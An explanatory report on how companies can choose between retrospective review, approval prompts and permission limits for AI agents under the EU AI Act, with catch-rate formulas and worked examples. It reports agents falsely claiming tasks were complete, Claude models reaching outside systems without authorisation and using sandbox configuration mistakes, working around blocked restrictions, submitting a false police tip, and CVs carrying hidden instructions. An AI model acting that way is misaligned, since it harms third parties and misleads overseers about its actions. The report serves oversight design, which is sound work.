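The fifth step also clears up an ambiguity in the claim that retrospective review is insufficient when residual risk is unacceptable. Residual risk depends on which measures are in place, so the company has to estimate it first without a reviewer, to see whether it needs one, and then with each mode it is considering. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the level of risk before any measures "inherent risk". This is a poor basis for choosing a mode because it ignores what the design already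 prevents.

The draft European standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is meant to turn Article 9 into a working process. Its public part describes risk as having two components, the probability of harm and its severity. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It includes property damage only where the damage can affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and it is not intended for risks to an organisation itself. The furniture shop could still use the process for its refunds.

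The draft, which may still change, went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* page lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page, the German enquiry ended on 11 November.

### Why permissions come before reviewers

Article 9 puts design ahead of other controls, and Article 14 directs human oversight in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. This order makes good practical sense because a reviewer of 2,000 rejections has to concentrate on each one, whereas a permission that the company has removed stays removed however busy she is. Removing the permission also shortens her list, which gives her more time for each remaining case.

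Limits on permissions, such as the daily cap on the shop's refunds, also restrict how bad the worst outcome can be. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) counts a residual risk as limited only when the harm the system can produce has credible limits. An approval prompt alone provides no such limit, because a careless reviewer can approve anything.

Nannini and colleagues report a rule of thumb that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. An agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data, and take autonomous action that affects individuals. The recruitment agent does all three. Its input is untrusted because anyone can submit a CV and hide instructions to the agent in it. The company can either remove the agent's permission to send rejections or leave it in place and involve a person.

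Restrictions stop being worthwhile when they remove the reason for having the agent. If the agent can't reject anybody, recruiters have to handle every unsuccessful application themselves. The company should therefore narrow the agent's permissions until the next restriction would cost more than a reviewer, and only then compare reviewers.

### A simple model of what remains

The following formula is an illustration, and no law or standard prescribes it:

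**remaining harmful actions = N × p × (1 − c)**

*N* is the number of actions in a period, *p* is the share that are harmful, and *c* is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that oversight stops or repairs before lasting harm occurs. If the company will allow at most *L* harmful actions to stand, then N × p × (1 − c) must be no greater than L. Dividing both sides by N × p and rearranging gives the catch rate it needs:

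**c ≥ 1 − L / (N × p)**

Suppose the recruitment agent sends 2,000 rejections a month and 1% of them, or 20, are wrongful, meaning that the applicant met the company's own criteria for the shortlist. If the company allows at most two to stand, oversight has to catch at least 1 − 2/20, or 90%, of the wrongful rejections before the post is filled. If only 0.1% were wrongful, there would be two, and the formula would give a required catch rate of zero.

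The catch rate, *c*, is the product of three parts: the share of actions that somebody checks, the share of mistakes that the checker recognises, and the share of recognised mistakes that the company repairs in time. If any one of these is very low, *c* is low even when the other two are high.

### Comparing three ways to check the rejections

For this example, we assume that a reviewer recognises 95% of wrongful rejections and takes three minutes to check an application. The 95% may be too high for somebody who reads CVs all day. The company could review every rejection within a week, review a random 10% within a week, or require a reviewer's approval before the agent sends anything.

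| Option | Catch rate | Wrongful rejections left | Staff time a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 20 | None |
| 10% sample, all posts still open | 9.5% | 18.1 | 10 hours |
| Every rejection within a week, all posts still open | 95% | 1 | 100 hours |
| Every rejection within a week, one repair in ten too late | 85.5% | 2.9 | 100 hours |
| Approval before sending | 95% | 1 | 100 hours |
| Approval in one minute, with 80% recognised | 80% | 4 | 33 hours |

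The 10% sample falls far short because even a perfect reviewer can't correct rejections she never reads, so it catches at most 10% of the mistakes directly. To reach 90% with this reviewer, the sample would have to cover about 95% of all rejections. A small sample can still reveal that the agent misreads foreign diplomas, for example, and the company could then search the remaining rejections for the same mistake. But that search would be a further review, and it would have to finish before the posts are filled.

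Reviewing every rejection within a week is enough if the posts stay open. If a reviewer finds a mistake on the seventh day and takes another day to contact the applicant, the post must stay open for at least eight days after the rejection. The company can arrange this by delaying offers. If one correction in ten comes too late, full review leaves 2.9 wrongful rejections, which exceeds the limit.

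When both catch 95% of errors, approval before sending leaves as many wrongful rejections as full later review and takes the same number of hours. But with approval, applicants never receive the wrongful rejections that the reviewer catches. Under later review, 20 qualified people read that they have been turned down, and some may accept another job before the company writes again. If the company counts those who do as lastingly harmed, the window for repair is shorter than the time to fill the post, and approval becomes more attractive. But a hurried reviewer who catches only 80% of errors before sending leaves four wrongful rejections, which is worse than a careful review a few days later.

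The reviewer will also flag some correct rejections by mistake. If she flags 5% of the 1,980 correct rejections, that adds 99 false alarms to the 19 real mistakes she catches, so fewer than one in six flagged applications is a real mistake. The false alarms don't count against the limit of two, but somebody has to look at all 118 flagged applications again.

What the reviewer approves also affects the catch rate. Zhu and Cai point out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in carrying it out. A recruiter might sensibly approve the rule "reject applicants with less than two years' experience" and never learn that the agent read 2016 as 2026 in one CV. Zhu and Cai want organisations to measure detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental workload and recovery. The company would learn very little about *c* from counting approval prompts.

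Narrowing the agent's permissions can reduce the recruiter time needed to meet the same limit. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 rejections are of applicants who lack a legally required licence, and 0.05% of these, or 0.6 a month, are wrongful. The other 800 then include 19.4 wrongful rejections. If the agent may reject only for a missing licence and a recruiter decides the other 800 cases with the same 95% accuracy, about 1.6 wrongful rejections remain a month. The recruiter spends 40 hours instead of 100.

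An arrangement that meets the limit could still be unlawful. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, among the rules that apply to recruitment agents. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so the company may need a person even for the 1,200 easy cases.

### Why averages mislead

The formula gives an average. If oversight leaves two wrongful rejections a month on average, and mistakes occur independently, the company will exceed two in about a third of months. To stay within the limit in 19 months out of 20, the company needs an average of about 0.8, which means a catch rate of about 96%, so the reviewer who recognises 95% falls slightly short.

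An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 rejected applicants have had a career break, and all 20 wrongful rejections are among them. The overall error rate is still 1%, but for this group it is 20%. Article 9 requires providers to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and other vulnerable groups. The recruitment company should estimate *p* and set a limit for each group it has reason to worry about.

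Averages are least useful for rare, very severe harms. Suppose a shop is choosing between two payment agents that would each make 1,000 payments a month. The first overpays by €10 in 1% of cases, which costs €100 a month on average. With each payment, the second has a one in ten million chance of sending €1 million to a fraudster, which also costs €100 a month on average. Over five years, the first loses about €6,000. The second most likely loses nothing, but it has a 0.6% chance of losing €1 million, which might bankrupt the shop.

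The shop won't discover this danger from experience in time, because the second agent would need more than 800 years to make ten million payments. It would expect a clean record over one year whether the chance was one in ten million or one in a million. The sensible response is to cap payments at, say, €5,000 so that no single payment can cause the large loss. Where no cap is possible, the company should consider separately from the calculation of *c* whether it or the affected person could bear the worst case even once.

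### The cost of waiting and of not acting

Requiring approval delays good actions as well as bad ones. Nannini and colleagues want providers to document the consequences of performing an action and of not performing it, including business continuity and time constraints. A two-day delay in sending rejection emails leaves applicants uncertain for a little longer, but the company could lose its best candidate if interview invitations are delayed that long.

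Waiting for human approval is sometimes more dangerous than letting an agent act first. If an agent detects at midnight that a thief has taken over a customer's account, and the reviewer arrives at nine, waiting for approval gives the thief nine hours. The company can reverse a mistaken suspension the next morning, so it should let the agent suspend the account at once and review the decision afterwards. A customer who can't log in for a night is harmed, but usually much less than one whose savings are stolen.

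The choice is hardest when both the action and the delay can cause irreversible harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, say that safety-critical manoeuvres in autonomous vehicles, such as avoiding a collision, require human confirmation or strict human authority. Neither can work when the car has half a second to brake. The manufacturer has to make the braking system reliable enough to act without approval, or restrict the car to conditions in which it is.

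Delay is partly an engineering problem. Nannini and colleagues propose software that traces which planned steps depend on a held action and lets the others continue. For example, while a rejection waits for approval, the agent can still schedule interviews for applicants already on the shortlist. After the reviewer decides, the software should check the dependent steps again before running them, because a reversed rejection may mean one more person needs an interview.

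### A decision procedure

A company can now work through each action in its inventory. It should narrow the agent's permissions first and use a cautious estimate of *p*.

1. **Check the worst single case.** If one failure would be intolerable and approval can't make it sufficiently unlikely, withhold the action from the agent. The agent may still prepare the work for a person to carry out.
2. **Calculate N × p without a reviewer.** If this is within the limit, nobody needs to check individual actions. Continuous monitoring is sufficient, and its job is to notice if *N* or *p* rises.
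3. **See whether harm becomes unacceptable only in bulk.** Continuous monitoring may be sufficient here too, provided that somebody can stop the agent in time. If the shop can bear 40 wrong refunds and a faulty agent would issue ten an hour, people have four hours to notice and pause it.
4. **Apply the timing test.** If repair can finish before the undo window closes, and the review reaches the required catch rate, retrospective review is sufficient.
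5. **Otherwise, consider real-time oversight.** It is sufficient if reviewers reach the required catch rate at the expected workload, and if the delay does less harm than the mistakes it prevents.
6. **If no single mode reaches the catch rate, combine them.** If no affordable combination reaches it either, withhold the action.

For the recruitment agent, the procedure stops at the fourth step if the company keeps posts open for eight days and treats the limit of two as an average. If the company fills posts within three days, weekly review fails and approval is the next option. If reviewers then catch only 80% because they lack time, the company has to hire more people, combine modes or stop the agent from sending rejections.

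Combining two checks helps most when they miss different mistakes. If hurried approval misses four of 20 wrongful rejections and a later review catches 60% of those four in time, 1.6 remain on average, and the combined catch rate is 92%. This calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to overlook a mistake the first one missed than any other mistake. But both may accept the same plausible explanation from the agent, so the second reviewer should preferably read the CV before seeing the agent's reasons.

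Organizations can also divide oversight among modes. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend its use. The radiologist then doesn't have to notice from single scans that the tool performs worse on one group.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering oversight according to the stakes, with a person approving each decision that exceeds a certain value or affects vulnerable people. It warns that approval becomes rubber-stamping at high volume, and calls approving every action of an agent on a long task "impossible by construction". That is persuasive for an agent that reads hundreds of files, but a company can still require approval for the few actions whose harm it can't repair.

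### Who sets the acceptable level

The limit of two wrongful rejections determines most of the result, but so far it has no justification. Article 9 requires the provider's measures to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Misalignment* makes the same criticism, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds that the Act leaves the provider or deployer to make part of the concrete assessment using abstract criteria.

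This creates a conflict of interest. If the company chooses a limit of ten, it saves money because half of the rejections no longer need full review, but the applicants bear the extra mistakes. *Acceptable Misalignment* distinguishes social acceptance from ethical acceptability, which matters in recruitment because rejected applicants seldom learn whether a machine misread their CV. If they accept the outcome without complaint, that is poor evidence that the risk was acceptable.

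If a provider sells the agent to 500 companies and each allows two wrongful rejections a month, up to 1,000 people a month could be wrongly rejected. Each company may find its own two acceptable, but the provider has to judge the overall residual risk of the system. It should therefore state a limit as a rate, here 0.1% of rejections, and also consider the total across its customers.

*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm Under the EU AI Act* connects acceptable residual risk with proportionality and with the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". On that view, a company that already meets its limit should still make improvements that cost little. If a clearer application form would halve the number of misread dates, for example, the company should change the form. Proportionality also means that the company need not spend €100,000 to prevent a one-day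 delay in a reply.

A company should set the limit before it sees the test results. Article 9 already requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined in advance. The company should also record who chose the limit, why, and what applicants or their representatives thought of it. These steps don't prove that two is the right limit, but they make it harder to raise it to four after a disappointing test.

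### How little a company knows about a new agent

The value of *p* is the weakest input. Suppose the company tests the agent on old applications whose correct outcomes are known from set criteria, checks 200 rejections and finds two wrongful ones. The best estimate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in the choice of cases, runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. At the low end, oversight would need to catch fewer than one in five wrongful rejections. At the high end, there would be about 70 wrongful rejections a month and oversight would have to catch 97% of them, more than the assumed reviewer can manage.

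For a new agent, the company should therefore plan for the high end and check every rejection at first. If it finds 20 mistakes among the first 2,000 rejections, the range narrows to roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, and the required catch rate is at most about 94%. The first month of checking protects applicants and provides the estimate for later months. The count will be too low, however, because reviewers won't recognise every mistake.

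The estimate can also go out of date. Punzi and colleagues describe how a provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may lack the technical information it needs to show compliance. Such a provider may not know what has changed when the model is updated, and an error rate measured in March is weak evidence of how a different model will perform in June. Applicants' behaviour changes too, for example when a website starts recommending hidden text that makes screening software give a CV a higher score.

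### Fixing the mode by action type or by case

The procedure assigns a mode to each type of action. Nannini and colleagues argue for a more precise approach, in which the system determines the level of oversight for each individual action before it runs, based on the general properties of that kind of action and on live information. For example, if an agent uses a credit-scoring model and the result is close to the decision threshold, the case should get more scrutiny. They add that no existing infrastructure does this in the way they think Article 14 requires.

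Reviewing only doubtful cases could save a reviewer time, but the saving depends on how well the live information picks out the mistakes. Suppose the recruitment company sends only the 400 applicants closest to the cut-off score for approval, and this group contains 15 of the 20 wrongful rejections. A reviewer who recognises 95% of the wrongful rejections she sees would catch about 14, or 71% of the total, and miss almost six. For her to catch 90% of the total, the group would have to contain 19 of the 20.

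Scores are especially unhelpful when the agent is confidently wrong. If it treats a career break as a lack of experience, it may place a good applicant far below the cut-off, where nobody checks its decisions. A safer rule is to set a minimum oversight mode for each type of action and use signals from individual cases only to move to a stricter one. The company can lower the minimum for a group of cases, such as applications with missing licences, if tests show that the group has a very low error rate.

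In some fields, the law sets a minimum level of human oversight. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) describes a defence surveillance case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do. The operator therefore could not replace approval with monitoring, however favourable the estimate of *p*.

### Risk tiers and graduated autonomy

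Kandikatla and Radeljić offer a simpler way to choose. They rate how much a model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, combine the two ratings in a matrix, and match the result to one of three forms of oversight. Under "human in command", people keep the authority to decide and the AI system only supports them. The other two forms are human in the loop and human on the loop. Their three worked examples come out as follows:

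| Use | Model influence | Consequence of a wrong decision | Risk | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loan approval | High | High | High | Human in command |
| Predicting student performance | High | Medium | Medium-high | Human in the loop |
| Scheduling patients | Medium | Low | Low to medium | Human on the loop |

The matrix is quick to use and good for a first sorting of many systems, but it is less useful for choosing how to oversee an agent's actions. An agent that acts alone normally has high influence, so it starts at medium risk even when the consequences are trivial, and Kandikatla and Radeljić allow either human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop oversight at medium risk. They rate the scheduling system's influence as medium because it makes no safety-critical decisions, but this bases influence on consequences, which the matrix already counts separately.

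Time and volume are also hard to fit into the matrix. Kandikatla and Radeljić include the chance of detecting an error before it does harm, but they don't say how a longer undo window should change the rating. The recruitment agent would probably get the same rating as loan approval, so a person would have to make every decision. Under the calculation above, full review within a week is acceptable if posts stay open, so the company has a reason to keep them open. The matrix is better when nobody can credibly estimate *p*, because a rough rating is more useful than a calculation based on an invented figure.

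Graduated autonomy lets an organisation change the mode over time. The organisation first requires human approval at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxes the requirement as the agent proves reliable. Practitioners quoted in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* widely expect this path. One who works with the energy industry wants people in the loop at the start and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence grows.

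Under the formula, the recruitment company could treat the system as reliable enough to stop checking individual rejections once *p* is no more than 0.1%, because the 2,000 rejections each month would then contain two mistakes or fewer on average. To support that figure with 95% confidence, the company would need to check about 3,000 rejections in a row without finding a wrongful one. It could collect this evidence in six weeks, provided that its reviewers recognise almost every mistake.

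No realistic period of good behaviour would be long enough to justify relaxing approval for the agent that might send €1 million to a fraudster. Reliability lowers *p* but doesn't change the severity or the undo window, so a good record is a reason to relax approval for actions that risk frequent, moderate harms, but only a weak reason to relax it for actions that risk rare disasters. The company should also restore the original checks whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change, because the record describes the agent as it was before the change.

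## Retrospective review

Retrospective review doesn't slow the agent down, but it can only be as good as the record that the reviewer reads.

### What to log

The furniture shop's log should let a reviewer judge each refund without asking the agent. She needs the customer's message, the order, the amount, the time and the delivery terms that applied that day. She also needs the versions of the model and instructions the agent was using, so that if wrong refunds begin an hour after somebody edited the instructions, she can find the cause quickly. Traceability also matters legally for high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced.

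The log should show when each undo window closes, so that the reviewer can start with the refunds about to leave the account. It should also record who checked each refund, what they decided and when any repair was complete. Without those entries, the shop can't work out its reaction time or catch rate.

The shop has to keep the log for longer than a mistake may take to surface. If it deletes entries after 30 days and a customer complains after six weeks, the reviewer has nothing to look up. But the log contains customers' messages, and keeping them for years creates a privacy risk. One compromise is to delete the text of the messages early and keep the amounts, times and payment references. The agent should not have permission to edit or delete any of the log.

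Two draft standards cover logging under Article 12 of the Act. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical specification, and the European prEN 18229-1 connects it to the Act, so that following it can eventually give a presumption of conformity. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was at public enquiry.

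CEN and CENELEC issued the European draft in May 2026. Its contents page has headings for events that help people analyse hazardous situations, events that may indicate a substantial modification of the system, and events that help the deployer monitor its operation. Other headings cover storage and retention, protecting the log, and continually reassessing which events to log. For remote biometric identification, a separate heading covers recording the people involved in review. The shop could use these headings as a checklist, although its agent isn't high-risk and the draft may still change.

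### Why the agent's own log is not enough

An agent's account of its work can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026) found that agents sometimes reported tasks as complete when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise. A reviewer who reads only the agent's log would approve such a task, because its entry looks the same as one for a completed task.

Suppose the furniture shop's agent logs "€40 refund issued" and emails the customer to confirm it, but the payment service rejected the request. The amount is right and the reason is sound, so the reviewer moves on. The customer is still waiting for the money. To catch this, the shop has to take a second record from the payment service and compare the two:

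- An entry in the agent's log with no matching payment suggests a false report of completion.
- A payment with no matching entry suggests an action that the agent didn't log, or somebody else using its login.
- A pair with different amounts suggests that the agent sent something other than what it reported.

A program can do this matching for every refund each night, leaving only the discrepancies for a person to review. The matching works best if the agent has its own login, because if it shares one with the accounts manager, the payment service's records won't show which of them sent a payment. The program should also compare final results, because a payment service may accept a request and reject it hours later.

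Matching does not show whether a refund was justified. The delivery refunds that the shop didn't owe would still match, because the agent reported them accurately and the payment service paid them. Someone still has to read the refunds and compare them with the delivery terms.

### Who reads the log, how soon, and with what authority

The reviewer should know the work well enough to disagree with the agent. At the shop, this should be somebody who has handled complaints, and preferably not the person who wrote the agent's instructions, because that person may well read the delivery terms the same way the agent did.

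Under the timing test, the longest acceptable gap between reviews is the undo window minus the time needed to read, decide and repair. If the shop holds refunds for 48 hours and needs three hours to review and repair, the gap can be at most 45 hours. A review every weekday meets that limit during the week, but the weekend gap is too long. The order of reading also matters, because a reviewer who starts with the newest entries may reach older mistakes after the refunds have been paid.

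She needs the authority to reverse refunds and to suspend the agent. Reversing a refund may require the accounts department, so the shop should agree in advance how quickly accounts will respond. She should be able to suspend the agent without anyone's agreement, because a mistaken suspension slows replies for a few hours, while a delay could lead to another day of wrong refunds. Restarting the agent is riskier, so a second person should confirm that somebody has fixed the cause. A deputy should hold both powers when the reviewer is away.

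The shop should also decide beforehand which findings will lead it to suspend the agent. It might search all earlier refunds for the same cause after finding one wrong refund, and suspend the agent after finding two with the same cause. Otherwise the reviewer has to argue for a suspension with a manager who is pleased with how fast the agent answers complaints.

### How many actions to check

If a share *p* of the agent's actions are wrong, a randomly chosen action is right with probability 1 − p. The chance that *n* such actions are all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

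**chance of seeing at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p when errors are rare. The last column assumes that each check takes three minutes.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Checks for a 50% chance of seeing one | Checks for a 95% chance | Hours for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 3 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 15 |
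| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 150 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 | 1,498 |

Rare errors therefore take many checks to find by sampling. About 300 checks are enough at an error rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, which is most of a month's work for one person. At 0.01%, the shop would need one person for most of a year.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every error she reads. If she recognises only 80%, *p* must be multiplied by 0.8, and at a 1% error rate she needs 373 checks instead of 299. The formula also assumes that the sample is a small part of the total. If the shop issues only 400 refunds a month and four are wrong, 211 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because each correct refund she rules out raises the error rate among the rest.

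Spreading the sample over time can reveal a fault much sooner. Suppose the shop issues 100 refunds a day, and 30 of Tuesday's are wrong because the delivery terms changed that morning. If the reviewer draws 300 refunds at the end of the month, she will almost certainly see the fault, but up to four weeks late. If she draws ten from each day and reads them the next morning, she has about a 98% chance of seeing it on Wednesday, for the same amount of work.

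### What a sample leaves uncorrected

A sample can be large enough to reveal a fault but still leave most errors uncorrected. If the shop issues 3,000 refunds a month and 1% are wrong, that makes 30 errors. A random sample of 300 refunds has a 95% chance of including at least one error, but it includes only three on average, leaving 27 uncorrected. If the shop grows to 30,000 refunds a month at the same error rate and keeps the same sample size, the chance of finding an error hardly changes, but the average number left uncorrected rises to 297.

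If the three errors share a cause, the shop can search the other refunds for it, as the recruitment company could with misread diplomas. Otherwise, the shop has to read more refunds or accept the loss.

Even if the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 300 refunds, the true error rate may still be as high as about 1%. That would mean around 30 wrong refunds that month.

### Random, risk-weighted and complete review

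Instead of drawing refunds at random, the reviewer can read those most likely to be wrong or to do serious harm. For the shop, these might be refunds close to the €100 cap, and any issued in the week after a change to the terms. Suppose the 300 riskiest refunds contain 18 of the month's 30 wrong ones. Assuming the reviewer recognises every error she reads, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Refunds read | Wrong refunds found, on average | Hours |
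|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 300 | 3 | 15 |
| Risk-weighted | 300 | 18 | 15 |
| Complete | 3,000 | 30 | 150 |

Risk-weighted review finds six times as many errors as random review for the same work, but it gives no information about the 2,700 refunds nobody reads. If the shop is wrong about which refunds are risky, its reviewer will keep reading the wrong ones. A random sample doesn't depend on the shop's judgment of risk, so it gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, which risk-weighted review does not.

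The shop can also split its reviews between risky and random refunds. If it reads the 240 riskiest refunds and 60 drawn at random from the rest, it might still find about 16 of the 30 errors. A random sample of 60 is too small to show much in one month. If the other 2,760 refunds contain 14 errors, the sample has only about a 26% chance of including at least one. Over a year of such samples, the chance rises to about 97%, so the shop would eventually learn that its way of judging risk misses some errors.

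Anthropic has used both narrow and broad searches on its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. The company chose transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then found a fourth incident from January. No sampling method would have helped, because the collection Anthropic was searching did not include those transcripts.

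Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed these in a second stage. People could not have reviewed them all, because at three minutes each that would have taken 460,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

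Checking whether a search finds known incidents again is a sensible test, but four is a small sample. A search that catches only half of such incidents still has about a 6% chance of catching all four, and one that catches 70% has about a 24% chance. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so a search that finds them may be worse at finding other kinds. Using Claude to review Claude has a similar weakness, since the reviewer may overlook whatever the original model treated as normal. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts that the search did not flag.

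Such searches can also reveal faults that haven't yet caused serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated monitors that searched past transcripts for escapes from sandboxes, the closed environments where Anthropic tests models. In tests run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, the monitors found no case of a model breaking out to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find configuration mistakes that models had used, though without compromising any outside system.

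### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The model was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

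The police statement that ABC News quotes makes it possible to divide most of the delay into the parts of reaction time:

| Part of the reaction time | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September | 72 days |
| Time to decide | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 9 days |
| Time to repair | The police found the tip in the website's records | At most 3 days |

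The nine days probably include some investigation as well as the decision to tell the police, but the published dates don't separate the two. The limit of three days follows from Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which reported on 10 October that the police had found the submission. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The delay from the tip to the notification was actually 81 days, and Anthropic took nearly nine-tenths of that time to discover the tip. If Anthropic had told the police within a day of its discovery, they would still have waited 73 days.

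The tip did little harm, but not because of retrospective review. The website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators, and ABC News notes that officials didn't explain why. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four categories of behaviour, and describes the impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but if the tip hadn't been marked as spam, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

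The case also shows why a reviewer needs records from both sides. The police had the tip in their system all summer but, Fortune reports, did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic had records of what the model did, but the website's records showed what happened to the tip afterwards.

Anthropic published the results of its search of 481 million transcripts on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the tip. Even if those transcripts included the Philadelphia run, a search for cases as serious as a break-in could easily have missed a form that anyone can fill in. To find this kind of mistake, a reviewer would select every action that sent something to an outsider. Fortune reports that most of the behaviours Anthropic disclosed involved Claude working around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task as given. A reviewer would therefore also do well to select runs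 in which a system refused the agent's request and the agent then succeeded another way.

Much faster review might not have been enough either. A reviewer who started at nine on Monday morning would have seen the tip more than 33 hours after the model sent it, but a detective could have read it on Sunday. Removing the permission is more reliable, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

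### Signs that review has become a formality

A growing backlog is the easiest sign to measure. If 100 refunds arrive each working day and the reviewer can check 90, then after 20 working days 200 are waiting and she is more than two days behind. If the shop holds refunds for 48 hours, it has already paid the ones she is now checking. She may still be working as carefully as on the first day, so the shop should track the age of the oldest unread entry as well as the number she completes.

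A lack of reversals is harder to interpret, because the agent may be very good. Suppose tests put its error rate at 1%, and the reviewer checks 300 random refunds a month. The chance that a quarter's sample contains no errors is about one in 8,500. If she reverses nothing in that time, either the agent is much better than the tests suggested or she is missing its mistakes. The shop can find out by adding 20 invented refunds with known errors to her queue. If she flags 19 of them, the agent has probably improved, but if she flags only six, the problem is that her review misses most errors.

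Reviewers who see only summaries may be unable to catch mistakes. "Refunded delivery fee, order arrived late" looks plausible whether or not the order arrived late. If the agent writes the summary, the shop is again relying on the agent's own account of its work. A reviewer can use summaries to choose which refunds to open, but she should base her decision on the order and the payment record. The time she takes is a clue to whether she checked them. If she approves 300 refunds in 20 minutes, she has spent an average of four seconds on each.

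### When retrospective review is enough by itself

For some actions, reviewing a small random sample is enough. If the shop's agent also sorts complaints into categories, a wrong category wastes perhaps a minute of a colleague's time, so the shop doesn't need to find or correct every error. The sample only has to show when the agent starts making many errors.

If the shop wants to recover nearly every wrong refund, it has to read all refunds, or a selection that includes enough of the wrong ones to reach the required catch rate, and correct each error before the money leaves. A four-day hold would make this possible over a normal weekend if the shop employs enough reviewers to keep up and matches the agent's log with the payment service's records. The daily cap also has to limit what the agent can pay out between two reviews to an amount the shop could afford to lose, since a reviewer may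 be ill on the day the agent goes wrong.

Retrospective review is not enough by itself for an agent that can send tips to the police. If a detective searches for a witness because of a false tip, a correction can end the search but can't recover the time already spent.

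## Real-time oversight

An approval prompt could have stopped the false tip in Philadelphia before the police received it, if somebody had read the text and refused to send it. Later review can't offer that opportunity, but a large experiment in 2026 found that people take it less often than one would hope.

### From the hold to the final check

Suppose the furniture shop's agent wants to refund €300 for a damaged table, and the shop requires approval for any refund above €100. The request goes through four steps:

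1. The software holds the refund. The hold sits between the agent and the payment service, so the agent can't get past it by ignoring an instruction to wait.
2. The reviewer sees who would get the money, how much, and what the shop has already refunded on that order. The software takes these details from the order and payment systems, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.
3. The reviewer approves the refund, changes it or refuses it. If she does nothing before a deadline, the software refuses it.
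4. Just before paying, the software checks that nothing relevant has changed since the prompt appeared.

The last step is easy to leave out. Without it, if the prompt appears at ten, a colleague refunds the same customer by phone at eleven, and the reviewer approves at noon, the customer is refunded twice and gets €600. The reviewer's decision was reasonable given what she saw, but that information was out of date. Her approval should also cover only the refund on her screen. If the agent then changes the amount or the account, it needs a new approval. If it sends the same request twice, the software should pay only once.

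When nobody can undo an action, it is safer to treat a missed deadline as a refusal, because a reviewer's absence then delays the payment instead of letting it through. If silence counted as approval, the reviewer would have only a veto, and when she missed the deadline, the hold would protect the shop no better than delaying the refund without any review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict version of this rule in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. After an automated reviewer has blocked the agent three times in a row, or 20 times in a session, the software stops and asks a person. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, it ends the process. That may leave a task half finished, so a company that copies the rule should test what state its agent leaves behind.

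### Showing the reviewer what an action will do

A reviewer can read a proposed action carefully and still not know its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that removes files left from an earlier build and rebuilds the program. A file in the project determines what gets removed, so the same command text can delete only the build folder in one project and the source code and its history in another.

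The Caper system runs each of an AI agent's commands before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a snapshot of the closed environment where the agent works, runs the command there with the network switched off, and condenses the result into a short report of files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. A language model compares the report with what the user asked for. If the model allows the command, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

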